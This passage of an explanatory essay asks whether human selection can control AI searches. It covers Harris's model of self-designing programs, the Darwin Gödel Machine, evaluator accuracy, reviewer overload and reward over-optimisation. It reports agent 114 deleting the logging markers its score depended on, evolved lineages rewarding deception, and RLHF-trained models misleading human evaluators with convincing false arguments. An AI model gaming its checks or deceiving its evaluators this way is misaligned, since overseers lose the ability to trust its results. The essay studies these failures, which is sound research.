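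### Candidates that design their successors

In the models so far, the proposer is separate from the candidates. In Harris's model, each candidate is an AI program that proposes the next candidates. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and Harris calls this amount the program's fitness. The programs determine what those descendants are. Whether this still counts as breeding is disputed.

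The model starts with one program and proceeds in generations:

yₙ(t+1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

Here yₘ(t) is the amount of program m running in generation t, fₘ is its fitness, and Qₙₘ is the probability that m proposes n as a successor. People affect the process only through f. Harris treats Q as outside their control, since a program does what its code makes it do. The possible programs form an infinite branching tree, and no line of descent returns to an earlier program.

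Fitness may not rise under these conditions, even though people keep giving more resources to the programs they prefer. In biology, a theorem by Ronald Fisher shows that it does rise in the special case where offspring are exact copies of their parents. Average fitness then increases in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average, which is never negative. Frank uses an equation that divides change into a part due to selection and a part due to change in the candidates themselves, and exact copying leaves only the first part. Self-designing programs bring back the second part, which can be large and can either raise or lower fitness.

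Harris's simplest counterexample is a tree without branches. Each program proposes exactly one successor, and each successor is worse than the last. People can allocate resources however they like, but they never have a second candidate to choose, so fitness can fall to zero.

Even with branches, people may not get more of what they preferred at first. Suppose the first program proposes A and B in equal amounts, and people give A a fitness of 3 and B a fitness of 1. But all of A's descendants have a fitness of 1, and all of B's have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's line is three times as large as B's. After three generations B's line is ahead, and after ten it makes up more than 99% of the population.

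Harris summarises this long-run success in a number called the lineage exponent:

gₙ = lim (⟨f(0)⟩ₙ × ⟨f(1)⟩ₙ × … × ⟨f(s−1)⟩ₙ)^(1/s) as s → ∞

where ⟨f(t)⟩ₙ is the average fitness of n's descendants after t generations. It is the factor by which the line grows per generation in the long run, 1 for A and 2 for B in the example. (In some trees the growth never settles down, and Harris then uses upper and lower limits.) A descendant's exponent can be lower than its ancestor's but never higher, because the ancestor's line includes the descendant's. If a line's exponent is below that of the first program, its share of the population eventually shrinks to nothing, at least when all the exponents exist.

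People's preferences still matter here because they also set the fitness of the descendants. But selection spreads the ability to design successors that people will reward, and people cannot see those successors when they judge A and B. To compare the two lines properly, they would have to predict what each program will propose many generations later.

Harris then looks for conditions that guarantee improvement. If every program has at least some fixed probability η of proposing a successor as fit as itself, long-run growth is at least η times the highest fitness of any reachable program, but average fitness can still go up and down forever. A stronger condition, which Harris calls η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of proposing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever proposes further copies of itself. If fitness has an upper bound, η-locking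 ensures that average fitness converges to the highest reachable value. Good designs are never lost, because even if a program with a fitness of 2 designs mostly poor successors, its locked copies keep doubling every generation.

This is encouraging for the premise, since people could require locked copies, much as a programmer keeps backups. However, "reachable" means reachable through what the programs propose, so no choice of rewards can produce a better design that no program in the tree would ever suggest. And if fitness has no upper bound, a large share of the population can repeatedly have very low fitness, even with locking.

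High fitness also doesn't guarantee usefulness. Harris models a program's utility to people as random, with an average that depends on its fitness. If that average is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness, expected utility converges along with fitness under the locking condition. If utility has no lower bound, expected utility may not converge. For example, if the share of harmful programs in the population halves every generation while the damage each would do triples, expected damage grows by half each generation, even though almost every program soon has nearly maximal fitness. In Harris's extreme case, a single program of zero fitness is a catastrophe, and even a small chance of one outweighs everything else.

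The last result concerns programs that deceive the people evaluating them. Harris supposes that fitness is the sum of contributions from real capability and deception, and that the two are inherited independently. With locking and bounded fitness, both then rise to their highest reachable values. If capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 5, an honest program can reach a fitness of 10, and an equally capable deceptive one can reach 15. The deceptive line then grows 1.5 times as fast, so after ten generations its size relative to the honest line has increased by a factor of 58.

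This follows almost directly from the assumptions, since a search that rewards deception can be expected to produce it. The result could change if deception took effort away from capability, or if evaluators caught it often enough to make it a handicap. Harris suggests basing reproduction on performance at well-defined tasks instead of human judgement, which could remove the reward for deceiving people, though not the reward for exploiting flaws in the tasks. But machines can check only part of what people want, so the more people rely on such tasks, the less the search reflects their aims.

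Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Programs in it do not communicate, form coalitions, combine their code or change their designs in response to what people do. The last omission is especially important, because a program that worked out what its evaluators would accept and designed successors to suit them would be much closer to Romer and Rosenthal's setter. The model also understates human control by treating proposals as wholly beyond it. In practice people choose the first program and can restrict what it may change.

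### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A small working system with this division of labour already exists. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for real AI systems, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead.

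Each agent consists of a language model and Python code that gives the model tools and organises its work. The search starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, a parent agent reads the logs of its own attempts at a set of programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The system tests the new agent on up to 200 tasks. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive from which later parents come.

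Before each run, people chose two benchmarks, SWE-bench (repairs to real Python projects) and Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages). They also wrote the rule for picking parents, which favours agents with high scores and few children but gives every agent in the archive some chance of being picked. The agents could not edit that rule or the language model. Once a run had started, no person had to approve the agents' changes.

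Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on the SWE-bench tasks and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. The improved agents could view and replace parts of a file instead of whole files, and could make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. The gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

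In one comparison, the original agent designed every new agent, instead of the improved agents designing their successors. Scores rose early on and then levelled off. The benchmark was the same, so the difference in results came from which agents did the designing. In both cases the agents got better at coding, which the benchmark measured. People set the direction by choosing the benchmark, but the agents that designed the successors determined how far the search got and by what means.

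The line leading to the best SWE-bench agent also passed through two agents that scored lower than their parents, so a judge who kept only improvements would have ended it. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, was designed for this problem. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search with a measure for a whole clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. This is similar to Harris's lineage exponent, although any real system has to estimate the measure from the few descendants it has seen.

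In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the search a different goal, to stop agents from making up tool calls. When its input was very long, the language model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and result, such as a report that all tests had passed when none had run. The researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log for every real tool call, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a call. Agents scored up to 2 points for avoiding this and for using real tools throughout.

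Agent 96 scored 1.67 legitimately, with changes that included a step to remove imaginary tool calls from the output. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications in its line, but it had deleted the code that added the markers the check relied on, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone. The checking functions were hidden from the agents, and Zhang and colleagues report that such gaming was more frequent when the agents could see them.

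Agent 114 had the better score, but the researchers could tell that it wasn't the better candidate. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that this was possible because the archive records every change to the code. The company adds that the gaming was easy to detect in this case but that preventing it needs more work. People can read a few hundred short changes, but checking would be much harder if a system rewrote large parts of itself in every round.

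*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the agent can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. People still choose the tasks in these experiments, but they determine less of how the search gets from one candidate to the next.

### Creativity, control and limits on the generator

Loosening control in this way is attractive because a search with fewer restrictions can find things that nobody thought of. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) argues that there is a basic tension between control and this kind of discovery in open-ended search, which aims to keep producing new things instead of converging on one target. Jeff Clune later co-led the work on the Darwin Gödel Machine.

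Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what the designer ultimately wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In an ordinary search, the reward usually translates the designer's wish directly. In an open-ended search, it is often a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. Natural evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet it produced humans, who use birth control. They compare the designer of an open-ended search to the regulator of an economy, who sets incentives and has to wait to see how people respond.

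To illustrate the tension, they imagine two societies trying to develop a technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything. In the other, an agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other. The open society will probably make more discoveries, including some it would have been better off without, such as new weapons. The controlled society may never get the technology at all.

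Ecoffet and colleagues cite mixed historical evidence. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, so the products of an open-ended process can respond well to later selection. Cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and left the pest unaffected. The two cases are less contradictory than they look, because the breeders decided which foxes mated, while nobody chose among the toads. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations because the subject is so little studied.

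A more creative search is not always harder to control. In Woolley and Stanley's harder maze, people did much better when novelty search supplied the options than when they had only the ordinary ones. The more inventive generator gave them more control because they could see where each robot went and which routes looked promising. Ecoffet and colleagues cite these experiments and propose testing whether human choices can make the products of a search safer as well as easier to find. The extra variety is riskier when the chooser cannot see it, as with a deleted line of logging code.

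Another reply is to constrain the generator so that some candidates never come up. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a simple benchmark in which a search must discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that makes a robot hit a wall. This is hard because the search has to predict which candidates are bad before testing them. Where this is possible, it gives people more control than a veto, because they specify part of the result instead of rejecting it afterwards.

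The Darwin Gödel Machine already ran in an isolated environment with time limits, and its agents could change only their own Python code. Zhang and colleagues also mention the option of a part that the system cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. Agent 114 shows why such a part might be useful. Only an instruction protected the markers, and if the code that wrote them had been in a file the agents could not edit, they could not have gamed the score that way.

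But the honest line that led to agent 96 began with improvements to how the agent logged its tool calls. A ban on changes to the logging code would have prevented those improvements too. A ban covering only the markers would have allowed them, but someone would have had to foresee which code needed protecting.

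## Whether people can tell good candidates from bad ones

The third premise of the argument for human control is that people can tell good candidates from bad ones. No one does this perfectly, but a search can still make progress. However, the closer people's choices are to random, the less the result depends on what they wanted, no matter how many candidates they reject.

People can tell good candidates from bad ones well when the candidates differ a lot in visible ways, or when people can test each one many times. They do much worse when the differences are small, when the faults are rare, or when they have more to review than they can read.

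### How far an error-prone judge can get

Breeders use a formula to predict how much one round of selection will achieve. Cobb, Juma and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the rate of genetic gain in public-sector plant breeding programs*, trace this "breeder's equation" to Lush, and recommend it as a guide to where a breeding programme should spend its money. It counts only the worth that offspring inherit. If they inherit all of it, the equation is

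response = intensity × accuracy × spread of true worth

The response is how much better the selected candidates are, on average, than all the candidates on offer. Intensity is how many standard deviations the selected candidates' average score lies above the average for all candidates. *Selection accuracy* is the correlation, among the candidates on offer, between the judge's scores and the candidates' true worth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose scores are unrelated to worth. The spread is the standard deviation of the candidates' true worth. If it is zero, the candidates are all equally good and even a perfect judge gains nothing by choosing among them.

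Accuracy matters because a high score partly reflects worth and partly luck. If scores and worth both follow bell curves and accuracy is 0.5, candidates who score one standard deviation above the mean are, on average, only 0.5 standard deviations above the mean in worth.

When a judge picks the best-scoring of 100 candidates, the selection intensity is about 2.5. The winner will be about 1.25 standard deviations better than the average candidate if the judge's accuracy is 0.5, but only about 0.13 better if it is 0.05. Given two random candidates, a judge with an accuracy of 0.5 would pick the better one about 67% of the time, and a judge with an accuracy of 0.05 about 52%.

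These figures also measure how much control the person choosing has. If a second person wanted the opposite and picked the lowest-scoring candidate, the two results would be 2.5 standard deviations apart with an accuracy of 0.5, but only 0.25 apart with an accuracy of 0.05. Adding candidates hardly helps the less accurate judge. Picking the highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates raises the intensity to about 3.9, but that judge still gains only 0.19 standard deviations.

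Small gains can add up over many rounds, provided that each round offers fresh variation and the search doesn't lose what it has gained.

### Agent skills that selectors could not tell apart

Accuracy can be as low as 0.05 in practice. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied searches that improve AI agents without changing the language model inside them. A language model called the proposer writes candidate prompts, memories or sets of instructions called skills. The agent tries some tasks with each candidate, and a selector keeps the candidates that score higher. The same agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so each score depends partly on luck.

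Zeng and colleagues define the resolution of an evaluation as the smallest real improvement it can reliably distinguish from noise. They hypothesize that these searches stall because selectors cannot identify the better candidates, not because proposers fail to write any.

To test the selectors, they had a model write 100 skills and tried each one 8 to 15 times on each of 11 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. They showed the selectors only the first attempt, or the first two for selection rules from two published methods, and used the rest to estimate how good each skill really was.

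A selector that preferred the higher score picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time. The rank correlation between a skill's score on one attempt and its estimated quality was 0.054. Language models that judged the skills by reading a record of the attempt, without being told whether it had passed, picked the better one 45.4% to 49.0% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues compared these selectors with an oracle, an imaginary selector that has access to the estimated quality of every skill. The oracle's choices improved steadily as the number of available skills grew. The real selectors did about as well as random choice even with all 100 skills, and the oracle could match them with fewer than five.

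A simple example makes the result less surprising. If one skill succeeds 55% of the time and another 50%, and each gets one attempt, the better skill wins outright 27.5% of the time, the worse one wins 22.5% of the time, and they tie the other 50%. If a coin flip settles the ties, the selector picks the better skill 52.5% of the time. It would need about 540 attempts with each skill to pick the better one 95% of the time.

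The test may also slightly understate the selectors' accuracy. With as few as seven attempts left over to estimate quality, it was often unclear which of two skills was better. That uncertainty pulls every selector's measured accuracy towards 50%.

The evidence that the proposer had written better skills is weaker. Zeng and colleagues tried another 100 skills 16 times on each of ten tasks. They estimated that using the best skill for each task would succeed 61.8% of the time, compared with 58.4% from luck alone if all the skills were equally good. This 3.4-point gap ranges from 2.2 to 6.4 points under other settings of their statistical model, and the lowest figure is within the margin of error.

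Selection errors also built up as the searches kept candidates that had scored well by chance, round after round. In complete runs of two methods, the scores recorded during the search rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but when Zeng and colleagues tested the same versions more thoroughly, the real change was between a gain of 0.4 points and a loss of 3.2. Some published methods had reported gains large enough to stand out from the noise, but most of those gains came from faults in the grading. Repairing the faults cut the median gain from 17.6 points to 0.8.

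As one remedy, they propose measuring intermediate behaviour, such as whether an agent runs its checks in a way that lets it see what failed, as well as final success. The noise variance of that measure was 13 to 57 times smaller than that of pass-or-fail results. They present it as a diagnostic because an agent can score better on it without solving more tasks. They also recommend testing proposers and selectors separately, and publishing the amount of noise with every score.

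A more direct remedy is to test each candidate more times. When Zeng and colleagues averaged 16 validation attempts per task instead of using one, the mean final score over 16 runs rose from 61.4% to 64.4%. With single attempts, an ordinary candidate sometimes scored as high as 80% by luck. Later candidates couldn't beat that score, and the search stalled within four rounds.

This study used only automated selectors, so it does not show that people would have done equally badly. A person could have read the skills and noticed a wrong instruction, or run their own test. The language models that judged the attempts also had more information than a score, but they were all instances of one model.

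Someone who knows only that one candidate passed once and another failed once can't learn more from that than a program can. Researchers choosing between published methods are in a similar position. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results, none with an estimate of variance, in which a new method led its strongest rival by a median of 3.4 points. On Terminal-Bench, comparing one run of each of four methods identifies the best one 33% of the time, versus 25% for guessing.

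People can do much better when the differences are large or easy to see. The users who evolved robots for Woolley and Stanley's mazes could see each robot's whole route. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains on its programming tasks were far too large to be noise. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether their hypothesis applies to searches for programs that a machine can score the same way every time.

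### Failures too rare to see

Rare failures are a separate problem because a faulty candidate still passes almost every test. Suppose a candidate fails once in 1,000 uses on average. Its chance of getting through 3,000 independent trials without a failure is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure.

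The true failure rate may be much lower, or zero. But if people use the candidate 10 million times a day, the test results are compatible with up to 10,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 3 million trials without a failure.

Selecting from many candidates weakens the assurance that a clean test record gives. If a search offers 100 candidates that each fail once in 1,000 uses on average, about five of them will get through 3,000 trials each without failing. Someone who insists on a clean record will pick one of those five, and it will be no safer than the others.

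The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble later use and that any failure shows in outward behaviour, the only thing such tests record. Reading a candidate can sometimes reveal faults that testing misses. For example, a programmer may see at once that a date calculation will fail on 29 February, while a test on a random date has only a 1 in 1,461 chance of landing on that day.

### Reviewers with too much to read

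AI systems can now produce code faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A merged pull request is a proposed code change that has been added to the program.

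The company reached the goal after ten months. By then, about 90% of its pull requests came from AI, according to its own labels. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review on average.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

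A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and had nothing to add. Reviewers also don't seem to have checked AI-written changes less carefully than others, since those changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers who had merged an AI-written change were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

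Approval is a formality when the reviewer would have approved the candidate whether it was good or bad. A high approval rate doesn't prove this, because a reviewer who receives mostly sound work should approve most of it. Planting known faults is a better check. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty and a reviewer rejects 50 changes. If those are the 50 faulty ones, the reviewer's judgement is perfect. If only two or three of them are faulty, the reviewer has done no better than chance. The study by He and colleagues had no planted faults, so we can't tell from its data how many of the approvals were formalities.

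Some experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, do include deliberate errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from an AI, which were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of each gap exists because correct suggestions helped, but even the very experienced radiologists followed many of the wrong ones.

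An experiment in pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found a smaller effect. Medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's answer on whether the proportion was above 25%. Switching corrected a mistake in 29 assessments and introduced one in 38, about 7% of the total. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seems to have made the resulting errors larger.

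The 7% is not directly comparable with the mammogram results because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. The pathology experts had also made their own assessments before seeing any advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing earlier research, notes that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance.

The effort it takes to correct or reject a bad candidate also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. Rejecting a change in code review often takes extra work too, because the reviewer usually has to work out what is wrong and explain it, while approving the change may take one click.

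Reviewers who are no busier or less careful than before can also become less accurate because the candidates have changed. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that academic reviewers used to treat length and polish as signs of careful work, which was reasonable when writing well took a lot of effort. Now that AI can supply good prose for any paper, those signs no longer separate good work from bad, which lowers the accuracy term in the breeder's equation.

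### Making judgements more accurate

The simplest way to raise accuracy is to judge each candidate more than once. If a single trial has an accuracy of r and the errors in different trials are unrelated, the average of n trials has an accuracy of

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r²)

Averaging four trials raises an accuracy of 0.5 to about 0.76, while raising an accuracy of 0.05 to 0.5 takes about 133 trials. Averaging reduces only errors that vary from trial to trial, so if a judge always overrates polished work, repeating the judgement will not correct that.

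Plant breeders routinely repeat their trials, and *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* recommends better trials and more replication to increase accuracy. Cobb and colleagues also suggest deciding in advance how much better a new variety must be than the one farmers already grow. Their example is a rice that should yield 10% more than the popular variety Swarna under good conditions. Such a target helps a breeder work out how much testing is needed to detect the improvement.

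When the number of trials is limited, testing fewer candidates more thoroughly can give better results. The table gives the expected gain from 100 trials, in standard deviations of true worth, for two levels of accuracy per trial.

| Candidates tested | Trials for each | Gain at accuracy 0.5 | Gain at accuracy 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.49 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.35 | 0.24 |
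| 5 | 20 | 1.08 | 0.25 |

It makes sense to test fewer candidates when the judgement is noisier. With an accuracy of 0.05, testing five candidates gives twice the gain of testing a hundred, though the gain is still small.

Extra testing can also slow a search. In the full breeder's equation, progress per year is the gain per breeding cycle divided by the cycle's length in years, and Cobb and colleagues regard shorter cycles as one of the most promising ways to speed up progress. If testing takes up nearly the whole cycle, doubling the trials raises an accuracy of 0.5 to 0.63 but halves the number of cycles, so progress per year falls by more than a third. People who want more reliable choices may therefore have to accept a slower search, which is hard when their competitors don't slow down.

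Another option is to keep more candidates after the first, less reliable stage and test them further. *Genomic selection and genetic gain for nut yield* describes an Australian macadamia programme that evaluates about 2,000 seedlings and takes 1% into further trials. For a proposed scheme that would choose seedlings by genetic prediction, the paper assumes that 2.5% would go forward, to lower the risk of discarding an excellent tree. Keeping this larger share reduces the selection intensity only from 2.67 to 2.34.

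AI can also help people review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. They judged 81.8% of the points that only AI reviewers had raised to be correct. But a panel of three AI reviewers matched only 46.3% of a human panel's specific criticisms. The AI reviewers also repeated one another far more than people did (an overlap of 20.9% compared with 3.4%), so a second AI reviewer is likely to add less than a second human one.

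A pilot of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, had a mixed reception. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 53.9% of survey respondents found the AI reviews useful, while 49.4% said the AI had missed points that a human reviewer would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said an AI review had changed their view of a paper. These are opinions, and it would be better evidence of the reviews' value if conferences that used them accepted better papers.

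AI review is probably most useful when it points to a specific fault that a person can confirm. Using it as a reason to stop looking is riskier, because people who rely on an automated aid tend to miss problems it has not flagged. *Trusting the Tool* calls these misses errors of omission.

Checking a candidate is often easier than producing one, and this is the most general reply to doubts about human judgement. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is an answer. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research that found an AI's explanations reduce people's over-reliance on it when checking its output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

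Checking a candidate isn't always easier than producing it. Someone can prove that a program has a security hole by finding one working attack, but confirming that it has none before approving it may take longer than writing the program did. A search multiplies this work because someone has to check every candidate they might accept.

People can reduce this burden by accepting only candidates that come with easily checked evidence, such as a formal proof or a test that the old program fails and the new one passes. They then have to judge only what the proof or test doesn't cover.

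## Selection for satisfying the judge

Random errors in judgement slow a search but do not push it in any direction. Judges also make errors that consistently favour one kind of candidate, such as confident or flattering answers, and these errors can push the search towards that kind. They threaten the fourth premise of the argument for human control, which is that passing candidates have the quality being judged and do not merely appear to have it.

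Selected candidates tend to have more of the quality people want than the average candidate does, and also more of whatever else pleases the judge. The balance between the two depends on how much the candidates vary in each and on how strictly people select.

### Why bias is worse than noise

Suppose a shepherd wants heavier sheep and weighs the lambs on a scale that reads too high or too low at random. Some of the chosen lambs will be lighter than they seemed, but their offspring will not inherit the scale's error. Now suppose the shepherd judges by eye, and a thick fleece makes a lamb look heavier. Lambs inherit fleece thickness, so the flock gets woollier as well as heavier with each generation.

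A candidate's score can be modeled as the sum of its true worth and its appeal to the judge, where appeal is anything that raises the score without adding to the worth. If worth and appeal are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best-scoring of 100 candidates is then about 2.5 standard deviations, or 3.5 points, above average. Half of that comes from worth and half from appeal, about 1.8 points each.

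If appeal has a standard deviation of 2, twice that of worth, its variance is four times as large, and it accounts for four fifths of the gain. The winner now scores about 5.6 points above the average, with 1.1 from worth and 4.5 from appeal.

Random error in the judge's scores, if it varied as much as inherited appeal, would lower the accuracy term in the breeder's equation by just as much, so worth would rise equally slowly. But random error is drawn afresh each round, so it doesn't accumulate as inherited appeal does. Suppose the judge picks the best of 100 candidates in each of ten rounds, each new set varies around the last winner, and both standard deviations are 1. Worth rises by about 18 points in either case. If appeal is inherited, it also rises by about 18 points, and the candidates seem to have improved twice as much as they really have.

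Appeal can also be harmful in itself. In the example where appeal varies twice as widely as worth, the harm would cancel the whole gain in worth if each point of appeal brought a quarter point of hidden harm.

A rise in appeal also does not reflect what people wanted. Suppose one person wants short answers from an AI assistant, another wants long ones, and both respond well to flattery without noticing it. Selection can give each of them the length they want, but it will also give both of them flattery, which they do not control. In Harris's result, selection likewise raised deception along with capability.

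### When harder selection makes things worse

When worth and error both follow bell curves, a higher score always means higher expected worth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule, which in simplified form is

expected worth = score × Var(worth) / (Var(worth) + Var(error))

with everything measured from its average. The fraction is a half in the first example above and a fifth in the second. Selecting harder is wasteful under this rule, but it never lowers expected worth.

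When errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, selecting from a larger batch can give a worse result. For example, suppose worth varies as before and 1 candidate in 1,000 has a trick that adds 10 points to its score but nothing to its worth. A batch of 100 candidates contains no such trick about 90% of the time, so picking the top scorer gains about 2.3 in worth on average. A batch of 10,000 contains about ten candidates with the trick, and one of them wins. Because the winner is only the best of about ten, the gain in worth is about 1.5, compared with 3.9 if no candidate had the trick.

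Searching a hundred times as many candidates has made the result worse. If tricks also vary greatly in strength, a larger search mostly finds stronger tricks. The candidate with the strongest trick then wins, and its worth is likely to be about average.

Gao and colleagues observed such a decline in language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human judge. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons of pairs of responses. Then they used the small models to select high-scoring responses or to train a language model to produce them, and checked the results with the large reward model.

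As optimisation went on, the small model's scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell. This is called over-optimisation. With best-of-n sampling, the large model's score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the small reward model. The quantity d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected responses depart from what the original model would produce. For best-of-n, d depends only on n. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the gain would be 1.18 at n = 100, peak at 1.25 at about n = 1,400, and fall to 1.16 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions remained accurate up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, produced a similar curve with log d in place of the second d.

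Bell-curve errors alone cannot make the large model's scores fall, so the researchers infer that the errors had some other shape or that something else also went wrong. Larger reward models and more data improved the results. A penalty for departing from the original model worked much like stopping early. The ideal place to stop is the peak, which the researchers could see only because they had the large model's scores. Someone with only the small model would see its scores still rising.

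Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, using GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well.

More recent work asks how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. In the theoretical model of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the gain in true quality is at most

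σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the data, and p is the share of possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, selecting harder cannot raise this limit, because the data contain too little information about which responses are good. The logarithm also means that extra data pays off slowly. If the gain grew exactly as √log M, doubling what 600 comparisons allow would take 600⁴ of them, or about 130 billion.

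Aouad and colleagues tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The √log M curve explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain. Plain log M fit nearly as well in most of the tests, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. The pattern also persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the comparisons.

Both sets of experiments with a large reward model treated its judgments as the truth. They therefore measure how badly an imperfect imitation of a judge can mislead a search, but not the effect of the judge's own faults. When people are the judges, a search can also exploit their faults.

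### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the human judges. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce responses that score well with a reward model, which imitates people's preferences. The models in this study either answered questions about long passages, giving an argument for each answer, or wrote programs. Programs earned the reward by passing the two easiest tests, with no reward model involved. This rule roughly matched how the human evaluators checked programs.

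Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, model trained on judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, model trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
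| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' correctness. The evaluators worked at least as long as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the made-up evidence in them was more convincing. The wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled the evaluators far less.

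Later work casts doubt on how much these figures reveal about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The model in training received only the beginning, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question.

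Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading experiments with the full passages, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they restored the shortened passages and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell, so the passages explain much of the difference, though not all. They did not repeat the human study or test the other two set-ups, although they found that the programming task also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead people.

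The distinction between worth and appeal can explain both the original result and the failed replication. If neither the model nor the reward model is given the relevant part of a passage, the model can be right only by luck and the reward model cannot reward correctness, so almost all the differences that affect the score are differences in appeal. When both are given that part, a correct answer is an easy way to score well. The original figures are therefore a poor guide to training in general, but they may show a real risk in tasks where neither the candidate nor the judge can determine the truth.

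### The GPT-4o update that users liked

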